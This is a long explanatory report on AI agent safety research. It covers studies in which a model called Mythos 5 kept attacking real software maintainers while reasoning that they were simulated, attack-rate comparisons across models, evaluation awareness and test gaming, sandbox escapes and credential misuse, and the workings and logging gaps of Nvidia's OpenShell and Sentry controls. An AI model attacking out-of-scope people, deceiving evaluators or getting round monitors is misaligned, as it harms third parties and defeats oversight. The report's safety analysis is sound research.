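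The researchers took the record of the incident up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and had the model's work condensed into a summary. They corrected wording that made real people sound artificial, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation. In some versions they also added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the attack would have real consequences for real people, or that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets. Each model had 25 runs at each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, or 225 runs in total. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the same situation.

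With about four clarifications in place, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued attacking. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued in every run (preparing an attack counted as continuing). The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which stated that the maintainers were real outsiders and told the model to undo what it had done to them. With this section added, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs.

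The explicit prohibition therefore had a large effect, while information about who would be harmed had almost none. A developer would normally put such a prohibition in the agent's main instructions, where it might work better than in a summary. But with 3 failures in 25, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and even 3% is high for an agent that has just read an order to stop.

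Three other Anthropic models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on which question the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight at most for the others. Opus 5.5 did not attack. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis because it recognised too often that it was in a simulation.

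Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's reasoning as a form of "motivated reasoning", which reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for believing that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, present in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of answers, Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial world, although it was a 2026 model.

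All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also reached that conclusion more often as an attack went on, even though the new information was usually evidence against it. Together, these findings are good evidence of a bias in the model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the bias arose because training rewarded the model for completing tasks, but they did not have detailed information about how Anthropic trained it.

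This bias also makes agents harder to supervise. A monitoring program that reads an agent's chain of thought will see the agent confidently explain that the target is part of the exercise. For this reason, Anthropic has concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident.

### Comparing eight models

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran the 100-scenario evaluation on eight models. The ranges in the table are approximate and treat all runs as independent.

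| Model | Developer | Runs | Runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | 56% to 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | 27% to 37% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | 5% to 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | 5% to 10% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | 0.4% to 2.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | 0.1% to 1.9% |
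| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | up to 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | up to 0.6% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst of the eight models, and chance cannot explain the drop from its 60% to its successor's 0.3%. The four models at the bottom are too close together to rank with confidence. GPT-6 Astra scored 32% here and 29% in September, a difference that could be due to chance.

A low score can have several causes. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason in their chains of thought was a practical obstacle. The other models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's score of zero may therefore reflect limited ability more than restraint, and OpenAI's more capable models did score higher. Opus 4.8 wrote so much that 153 of its 200 runs reached the text limit before the turn limit, so its score of 8% may be too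 low.

The improvement in Anthropic's newer models is the hardest result to interpret. Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would act as intended, in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. The newer models may have learned to respect the limits of a task or become better at spotting a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

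### How many runs a test needs

An agent that completes 3,000 independent runs without a failure may still have a true failure rate above zero, so researchers calculate the highest rate that reasonably fits the result. If the agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. For the 300 clean runs of Opus 5.5, the bound is about 1%.

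At a failure rate of 0.1%, an agent that handled a million tasks a day would still fail 1,000 times a day. To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in 100,000, a researcher would need 300,000 runs without a failure.

Comparing two models can take even more. In November 2026 Anthropic reported how often its models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. The rate was 3.1% of scenarios for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power of the test) and accept a 5% risk of reporting one that does not exist (its significance level). For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed for each model is then roughly:

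n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

A researcher needs a little over 121,000 runs of each model to tell 3.1% from 3.3%. To tell 3.1% from 39%, the formula gives 17 runs, which a correction for small samples raises to about 25. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so small differences take many more runs to detect.

If each run of an open-weight model took one GPU-hour at $3, then 3,000 runs would cost $9,000 and fit within a Gateway award on the AI Research Resource. Distinguishing a rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3% would take about 243,000 GPU-hours for the two models together and cost about $730,000. That is 1.5% of what Nvidia's annual $50 million would buy at that price, but far beyond most university groups. It would also rarely be worth the money, because a difference of 0.2 percentage points in one artificial setting has little practical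 meaning.

The same hours would be better spent testing more scenarios. The calculations assume that runs are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario tend to end in similar ways. In the extreme case where the scenario alone determined the outcome, 3,000 clean runs spread over 100 scenarios would count as only 100, and the upper bound would rise from 0.1% to 3%. Runs are also not independent when agents share what they have learned, as OpenAI's did in July.

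Reading the transcripts also takes compute. After its own incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour, iTnews reported. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search. The company had first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, but it later discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious.

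### What more runs cannot fix

More runs reduce the effect of chance but do not correct faults in the test itself. In the October comparison, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Repeating the test ten times would only measure more precisely how it behaves in surroundings it has recognised as fake. Such statements appeared in 24% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and fewer than 10% of the other models' runs, so the results for these models are easier to interpret. All 100 scenarios were cybersecurity challenges, and Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about how the agents would behave in other work.

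Järviniemi and colleagues advise researchers not to dismiss an attack when the model has described its surroundings as simulated, since Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated. They also cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. Their advice is sound as a precaution, but the attack rate in an unconvincing simulation is still not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

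A task can also contain a mistake. UK AISI describes a cyber evaluation that an accidental misconfiguration had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. AISI learned something important about the model's behaviour, but repeating the task could not have measured the model's skill at it.

Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 0.1% of runs, and the grader catches 90% of those cases but wrongly flags 1% of the good runs. The measured rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true one, and nearly all the flagged runs will be false alarms. More runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error. A researcher has to read the flagged transcripts, along with a sample of the unflagged ones to find out what the grader missed.

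*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. The few runs that the grader flagged looked at first like false alarms, but closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions and the grader was right.

Evaluation awareness is probably the most serious of these problems, and it is growing. UK AISI's December post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also gave the figure. The paper behind AISI's post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that allow agents to be monitored are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

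Anthropic's own figure for the same model is lower because it measures something narrower. The company's reviewers use tools that show some of what happens inside a model as it works to look for signs that the model treats the situation as a test and that this affects what it does. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that they found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction. Without that information, a reader cannot tell how far to adjust the scores in Anthropic's other safety tests.

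One way to measure the effect is to change only what the model is told about the test. Peralice took a task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, compared with a fall from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result is also relevant to AISI's 96%. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The method deserves a larger trial with many tasks. Compute would help, because every task has to run both with and without the added line.

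### Closed models and open-weight models

The studies of GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 required access that only the developers can grant, so an outside group could not have repeated either one, even with a million free GPU-hours. AISI had both models with their cyber safeguards off and could read their full chains of thought. For the October study, Anthropic and AISI agreed that a few researchers on each side could analyse the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. METR's team depended on OpenAI in the same way.

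Any paying customer can use Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on, but an organisation that wants Mythos 5.2 must apply and show that it does beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At that price, a long agent run that read two million tokens and wrote 200,000 would cost $24. A 500-run test, the size of AISI's, would cost $12,000, and 121,000 runs would cost $2.9 million.

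*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that outsiders audit several developers' models with deeper access than public disclosures allow, either by working inside the companies or through an independent verification body. Current disclosures rely largely on the developers' own evaluations. Either kind of audit would help research on closed models more than additional GPUs would.

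Open-weight models avoid most of these restrictions. A research group can run one on rented GPUs as often as its allocation permits, read everything the model writes and keep the same version for as long as it likes. To study evaluation awareness, researchers could also look for internal activity that accompanies the model's suspicion that it is being tested, suppress it and see whether the model then behaves worse. The group would still need a second model to simulate the environment, as Opus 5 did for AISI. A capable open-weight model could do this on the same GPUs, though a weaker simulator would make more of the mistakes that reveal a test.

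Open-weight models now show enough evaluation awareness to make such studies useful. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the research lab Neo Research had found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly the level of American models in a few months. Methods that work on these models may also work on closed ones, but researchers can confirm this only by running the same test on a closed model, with its developer's permission.

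## Building safeguards for agents and open models

OpenShell and Sentry, the Nvidia products named in the research programme, both predate the pledge. They help an organisation control the agents it runs. They do little to stop someone else from downloading an open-weight model and retraining it to cause harm, so developers have to address that risk mostly before release.

### What OpenShell and Sentry do

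Nvidia's engineers assume that an agent cannot be relied on to police itself. In *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform*, Nvidia (2026) compares agents with early web pages, which could infect a visitor's computer until browsers began running each page in isolation. It cites recent cases in which agents left their test environments, and argues that controls should be placed where the agent cannot reach them.

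OpenShell does this in software. *How NVIDIA OpenShell Reference Architecture Secures and Governs AI Agent Workloads at Scale* (Nvidia, 2026) describes its four parts. The sandbox encloses the agent and restricts which files and processes it can use. The supervisor runs separately and checks the agent's outgoing requests against a policy, which is a file of written rules. The gateway manages the sandboxes and their policies. The policy prover checks mathematically that a policy grants no more than the maximum an organisation has set, but it cannot check whether that maximum is sensible.

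Sentry adds a second layer in separate hardware. It runs on Nvidia's BlueField-4, a network card with its own processors, which Nvidia's design places on the only path between the agent and its model. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (Nvidia, 2026) explains that the software inspects traffic on that path and applies access rules to it. Sentry also reads the memory of the agent's environment for signs of tampering or misbehaviour, and Nvidia says it can contain an agent within milliseconds. It does not depend on the host computer, so it is meant to keep working even if an agent has taken control of that computer.

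Dina called Sentry a reference design, but Nvidia calls it a "security software framework". The reference design consists of OpenShell, Sentry and the hardware they run on.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent in OpenShell to read a meeting's minutes and post a summary on the team's project website. Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes most of what happens next.

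Before the agent starts, OpenShell gives it a user identity without administrator powers, and the supervisor confirms that the sandbox's boundary is in place. The minutes are in the agent's working folder, where it can read and change files. It can read but not change the main system folders, and it can open other folders only if the policy lists them.

The agent needs a language model to write the summary but has access to none by default, so the operator must attach a model provider and permit the connection. The agent receives a placeholder instead of the real access key, so it cannot leak the key. OpenShell substitutes the real key only when a request goes to an authorised address.

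Next, the agent tries to post the summary. OpenShell refuses every outgoing connection unless the policy lists both the destination and the program making it. The project website is not on the list, so the supervisor blocks the request and shows it to the operator.

If the operator approves, OpenShell adds the website to the policy and the agent can try again. The approval covers the website, not just this summary, so the agent can post there again without asking until someone destroys the sandbox. The operator can write narrower rules, for example to let the agent read pages on a site but not change them. By default, OpenShell only records violations of these rules and lets the requests through. Nvidia recommends starting in this mode to check that the rules are right, then switching to blocking.

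Nvidia's *Use Policy Advisor* describes an optional feature, off by default, that lets the agent propose a rule granting itself a narrow permission. A developer outside the sandbox approves the rule or rejects it with a reason. The developer is supposed to judge the rule itself and treat the agent's explanation as background, which is good advice given how readily Mythos 5 produced reasons to continue its attack.

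The log shows both the refused connection and the later successful one, with the time, program, destination and decision. Nvidia's *Sandbox Logging* explains that the supervisor keeps the log files outside the agent's sandbox. It describes entries for when OpenShell sets up file restrictions or has to skip a folder, but not for each time the agent reads a file. An investigator could therefore see that the agent had contacted the website, but might not be able to tell that it had read the minutes first.

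Operators can collect fuller records, including the agent's model calls and tool use if the agent's software reports them. This option, too, is off by default, according to Nvidia's *Observability Overview*. The log can also lose entries when the system is busy, so a missing entry doesn't prove that nothing happened. Nvidia's *OCSF JSON Export* describes collection as "best-effort".

None of these default steps checks whether the summary is accurate or repeats a confidential remark from the meeting. Operators can add software that inspects or redacts messages, but someone has to decide what it should detect. OpenShell is much more reliable at enforcing a clear rule about where data may go than at determining whether a particular message should be sent.

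### What is available and what has been tested

| Item | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Released as free, open-source software | Public code and detailed documentation |
| Sentry | Software framework that needs a BlueField-4 card | Nvidia's own description |
| Open Agent Safety Platform | Reference design combining the two | A partner's measurements of speed |

OpenShell is still new. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* lists version 0.1.7, released on 3 November 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. Nvidia supplies it without a warranty. Daws (2026) reported in *NVIDIA and over 100 partners launch open AI agent safety platform* that the wider platform launched on 28 September with more than 100 partners. The number of partners shows commercial interest, but it is not evidence that the controls work.

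The outside measurements Nvidia highlights come from CoreWeave, which found that sandboxes started more than three times as fast on Nvidia's Vera processors as on a leading conventional chip, and that agents completed their working loop 1.8 times as fast. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions the system stops, and Nvidia's documentation cites no independent test of that for either product.

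British researchers could test Nvidia's safeguards for agents. A useful starting point is an extra layer of isolation for Kubernetes, the software that many data centres use to manage their machines. This layer would limit the damage if an agent escaped its sandbox, but Nvidia leaves it off by default and has not verified that it works with the company's own GPU software. That compatibility matters to AI safety groups because they mostly work on GPUs. Researchers could test OpenShell on ordinary Linux machines, but Sentry requires BlueField-4 cards, which the British host may not have.

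### Why open-weight models need different safeguards

OpenShell protects only operators who choose to install it and write its rules. A company worried about its agent will do that, but someone who downloads an open-weight model to help with a crime will not.

Retraining can remove a model's refusals because they are a relatively shallow behavior. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests near the end of training, after it has acquired the knowledge needed to answer them.

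The release is also permanent. If a developer finds a serious fault, it can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the faulty one will keep their copies. The developer therefore has to test what the model could do after retraining, as well as how it behaves at release. SOFAIR will face the same problem if it releases the weights of capable models.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

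One approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration that included researchers from AISI and Oxford. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, using a keyword list to flag documents and then a classifier to check the flagged ones. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, and then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge.

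The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of related text. Earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. This is a serious limit for agents, because those with a search tool can look up what they never learned. Filtering also works only for harm that depends on specialised knowledge. It would not prevent an agent from deleting files without permission, because that requires only common knowledge, which developers could not filter out completely.

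Filtering whole documents also wastes useful text, since a long article may contain a single dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest, filtering multiplied the compute needed to reach the same performance on medicine by about 7,000. Filtering tokens also did less damage to other abilities than filtering documents. Token filtering became more effective as model size increased, which is encouraging, but these models were far smaller than the best open-weight ones.

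Both methods depend on labelling the data correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tried to reduce that dependence. The researchers trained a small model on Wikipedia, directed what it learned from biology articles into a chosen set of parameters, and then erased those parameters. When some of the labels were wrong, this removed biology with less harm to the model's other knowledge than filtering did. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after an established method for removing knowledge from a finished model. The result is preliminary because it comes from one small model, and general biology is a much broader target than weapons.

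These experiments need far more compute than most tests of agents. By a common estimate, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, roughly the scale of *Deep Ignorance*, would therefore take about 2.3 × 10²² calculations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, that is about 16,000 GPU-hours, or $48,000 at $3 an hour. Five such models would take 80,000 GPU-hours, which is more than a Gateway award on the AI Research Resource provides but only 0.5% of Nvidia's annual contribution at that price.

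By the same estimate, retraining one of these models on 300 million tokens takes about nine GPU-hours. Resisting that much retraining is an advance on earlier methods, but it does not show whether the models would resist someone with a large budget. The donation also cannot support many experiments at full scale. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 4.4 million GPU-hours, so training one filtered model and one unfiltered model for comparison would use more than half of a year's donated compute.

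### Measuring a safeguard

A benchmark has to measure both the harm a safeguard prevents and the useful work it disrupts, because a safeguard that blocks everything is safe but useless. For an agent, the benchmark would run the same tasks with and without the safeguard and compare the results.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | Harmful attempts stopped ÷ all harmful attempts |
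| Legitimate tasks wrongly blocked | Tasks that fail only because of the safeguard ÷ tasks that succeed without it |
| Added cost | Extra time, compute and human review for each completed task |

Each harmful task should be paired with a harmless one that is otherwise identical. For example, in the harmless version the agent sends a summary to the team's website, and in the harmful version the minutes contain a hidden instruction to send the whole file to a stranger. A safeguard that blocks both has failed to distinguish between them. The benchmark also needs an agent that attempts harmful actions fairly often, because otherwise there would be too few to test the safeguard on.

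Researchers would publish the tasks, the model, the software versions, the grading instructions and the complete policy so that others could reproduce the result. The policy can decide the outcome because the same OpenShell rule may block a request under one setting and only record it under another. Researchers should also keep some tasks private so that developers cannot tune a product to the test.

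A benchmark for open-weight models would measure how much retraining it takes to restore a dangerous ability and how much the safeguard reduces useful abilities. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined published methods that had seemed durable and found that small changes to the test could reverse the result. A fair benchmark therefore tries many kinds of retraining, repeats each one, and reports the safeguard's worst result as well as its average.

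### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose an organisation's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

The monitor correctly flags 95 harmful actions, but it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 1.9% of its 5,095 alarms are real. If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, checking a day's alarms takes 170 hours, or a day's work for about 21 people. Staff who find nothing wrong 98 times in 100 are likely to stop looking carefully.

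Blocking the flagged actions automatically would save the staff time but disrupt the agents' work. If a legitimate task takes 100 actions and each action has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of such tasks will be wrongly blocked at least once.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose a slower, more thorough monitor looks only at the 5,095 flagged actions, catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. About 90 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, which a person could check in a little over six hours, but the organisation would miss ten harmful actions a day instead of five. The calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. Two monitors built on the same model may well make the same mistakes, so researchers would have to measure their performance together.

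For half of the first monitor's alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 10,500. To show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate was that low, testers would have to run it on more than 31,000 harmless actions without a false alarm.

### Research on the donor's own products

Futurum Group's *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* asks in its subtitle whether OpenShell is an open standard or a product launch. OpenShell can be both. University research that helped make it a standard would also help Nvidia sell the hardware for the complete platform.

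Even without interference from Nvidia, a group that wants compute next year may choose to improve OpenShell rather than study whether a different design would be safer. The research on filtering training data addresses a danger that OpenShell and Sentry cannot, but it uses neither tool. If the people who allocate the compute favoured projects built on Nvidia's tools, that research could receive less, even though open-model security is one of the programme's stated subjects.

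Still, safety researchers need shared tools. A group that builds its own sandbox spends months on engineering, and other groups then struggle to compare results with it. OpenShell is free, its code is public, and Nvidia is unusually frank about the risk of relaxing each control. A researcher who finds a fault can show exactly where it is, and the fault matters to more people than one in a laboratory prototype would, if the tool is widely used. Anyone who dislikes Nvidia's direction can develop their own version of the code.

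OpenShell's benefit outweighs the concern if its use is voluntary. Sentry is a harder case because its design is of limited use to a group without a BlueField-4 card, even though Nvidia calls the combined platform an "open reference system design". Research that only improves Sentry would mainly help Nvidia's customers, while research on more general questions, such as how much safety an independent hardware monitor adds to a good software sandbox, would be useful to everyone, including Nvidia's competitors.

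Testing rival tools would do much to keep the research independent. An untested product can look better than a tested one because nobody has published its faults. Google's gVisor and Amazon's Firecracker are open-source isolation tools, and researchers could combine each with the same permission rules and run the same tasks on all of them. Someone other than Nvidia should maintain the benchmark and choose the settings, but each supplier could propose a configuration and comment on the results.

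Researchers can briefly delay publication while a supplier repairs a security flaw and still be free to publish, but they should set the date in advance and give Nvidia the same notice as any other supplier. They should publish the code, policies, failed runs and negative findings, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Another group could then repeat the test on hardware that Nvidia did not donate.

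## BOLD: open-ended learning led by Oxford

The British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) brings together five existing research groups at Oxford, UCL and Imperial. Its founding director is Jakob Foerster, a machine-learning researcher in Oxford's engineering department. BOLD is looking for ways to build AI that do not depend on training ever larger models on ever more data. Its members had already spent years working on agents that learn from computer-generated tasks, and the same methods could help testers find situations in which an agent misbehaves.

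### The groups and their partners

The five groups are FLAIR, WhiRL, DARK, AIRL and LASP, according to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call*. Foerster leads FLAIR and Shimon Whiteson leads WhiRL, both at Oxford. At UCL, Tim Rocktäschel leads DARK and Laura Toni leads LASP. Antoine Cully, a roboticist, leads AIRL at Imperial. The leaders intend to run all five as one laboratory with shared equipment, so they can attempt projects too large for a single professor's team.

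The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* sets out three lines of work. The first is a search for alternatives to backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. Backpropagation measures the error in a model's output, then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. It uses a lot of memory because the computer must keep each layer's intermediate results until the calculation gets back to that layer. The second is training AI to work with people, for example as a "co-scientist" that suggests hypotheses and helps test them. The third concerns robots that learn from little data, using only their onboard computers.

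Oxford wants BOLD's systems to "operate safely and effectively in the real world", but the project has no separate line of work on safety. BOLD has promised to release its training software, benchmarks and model weights, so other researchers could check its results.

Nvidia was a partner before the October pledge. At BOLD's launch, soon after the government announced the laboratory in June, John Josephakis of Nvidia said the company had already given the teams grants, compute and engineering support. The other industry collaborators are AMD, Iconic, Nscale and Era4. Nscale builds British data centres with Nvidia, so it is a plausible host for the donated compute.

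AMD's contribution is uncertain. Oxford said in its report of the launch that AMD will provide compute, but AMD's Thomas Zacharia described a memorandum of understanding under which the company "is exploring" ways to help.

### Public funding for BOLD and SOFAIR

BOLD's main funding is public money from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which is part of UKRI. On 23 June 2026, UKRI announced up to £60 million for BOLD and SOFAIR, as Saran (2026) reported in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*. The funding is to last six years. UKRI originally planned to spend £40 million on a single laboratory.

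Each laboratory gets about £8 million at first. UKRI will release more after an assessment of early progress and future plans in autumn 2026. UKRI had announced no result by early December, so the public record still showed about £44 million of the two laboratories' £60 million maximum as conditional. Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD* calls BOLD a £30 million laboratory, but £30 million is half of that maximum, and BOLD may receive less.

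UKRI set aside £2 million at each laboratory for at least ten doctoral students. BOLD plans to start with 18 doctoral students and 12 research fellows. Two companies, Iconic and Lendable, are paying for some of the student places.

If BOLD did receive £30 million, it would have £5 million a year, or about $6.6 million. If BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial together got 40% of Nvidia's donation and split it equally, BOLD's share would be worth $6.7 million a year, about as much as its annual public grant. The 40% is only a guess, but a share of that size could matter a great deal to a laboratory whose grant also has to pay salaries.

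### How open-ended learning works

Researchers normally choose an agent's training tasks in advance, and an agent that has mastered them learns little from repeating them. In open-ended learning, the system keeps generating new problems at the edge of the agent's ability, and there is no final task.

Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, with rewards for doing well. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) gives a more exact definition for this setting. The researchers know which situations an agent might face, but they either don't know how likely each one is or have no particular mix in mind. The agent must therefore be able to adapt to any of them.

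Automatic environment design is one way to train such an agent. Most papers call it unsupervised environment design, because no person selects the tasks. Take an agent that is learning to find its way through mazes:

1. A generator, often called the teacher, produces 1,000 mazes by placing walls at random.
2. The agent, or student, attempts each maze several times.
3. The software gives each maze a score for how useful it is likely to be in training.
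4. The student trains on the mazes with the highest scores, and the cycle starts again.

Mazes that once scored well become too easy as the student improves, and harder ones take their place. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) added a step that makes small changes to high-scoring mazes, such as moving a wall, and keeps the variants that also score well. The mazes start simple and become complicated without anyone designing them. Foerster and Rocktäschel were co-authors.

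### Regret

The choice of score decides what the agent learns. An obvious choice is to favour the mazes in which the student does worst, but this would fill the training with mazes that have no way out. Regret avoids the problem by comparing the student with the best possible agent:

regret = best achievable return − the agent's return

The return is the total reward from one attempt, averaged over many attempts. If the best possible agent would earn 0.9 in a maze and the student earns 0.4, the regret is 0.5. In a maze with no way out, both earn nothing, so the regret is zero.

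Regret also comes with a theoretical guarantee. Suppose the teacher always looks for the maze with the highest regret, the student always tries to reduce it, and training reaches a point where neither can do better. The student then has a minimax regret policy, which means that no other way of behaving would have a smaller regret in its worst maze. Written out, with π for the student's policy and θ for the maze, the student is solving:

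minimise over π the maximum over θ of regret(π, θ)

Nobody knows the best achievable return in a newly generated maze, so researchers have to estimate it. One method trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' returns. Another measures how far the student's results exceed its own predictions, because a gap suggests that it still has something to learn.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) found that the common estimates of regret instead tracked the student's success rate, and that students were spending much of their training on tasks they had already mastered. Foerster co-wrote the paper, so his group was correcting a method he had helped to develop.

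### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues replaced regret with a simpler score for tasks that end in either success or failure. If p is the student's success rate on a task, then:

learnability = p(1 − p)

A task that the student completes half the time has a learnability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible. At a success rate of 95%, learnability falls to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, about a fifth as much. It is zero for a task that the student always or never completes. Tasks that produce many successes and many failures score highest because the student can learn from the difference between them.

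Training on these tasks outperformed the earlier methods in mazes and a simulated robot navigation problem. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) later used learnability to select its own training levels.

The software also has to estimate the success rate, which takes compute. If the true rate is 95% and the student makes ten attempts, it has a 60% chance of succeeding in all ten. The software would then score the task at zero and might drop it, although the student still fails one time in 20.

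### When the choice of tasks distorts training

Training can stall even when regret is measured perfectly. Suppose a maze's exit is behind one of two identical doors. The best agent for that maze goes straight to the right door, but the student has to guess, so some regret always remains. The teacher may keep choosing this maze while the student stops improving at others. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* and proposed a method that preserves what the student does in such mazes while it continues learning in the rest.

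A teacher that favours hard cases can also mislead the student about how common each case is. Suppose a parcel in a real warehouse is behind the left door 90% of the time, but the teacher puts it there only half the time because the student finds the right-hand cases harder. The student may learn that it doesn't matter which door it tries first. In the warehouse it would then choose wrongly half the time, whereas always trying the left door first would be wrong only 10% of the time.

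Grefenstette, Rocktäschel, Foerster and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed how to correct for this. Their method still trains on an uneven mix of cases but judges the student's choices by the real probabilities. They proved that the best policy under real conditions remains the best under this training, and their experiments supported this. The same distortion could affect safety training, because an agent trained mostly on attacks might treat ordinary requests as hostile. The correction requires good estimates of the real probabilities, which are hard to get for rare attacks.

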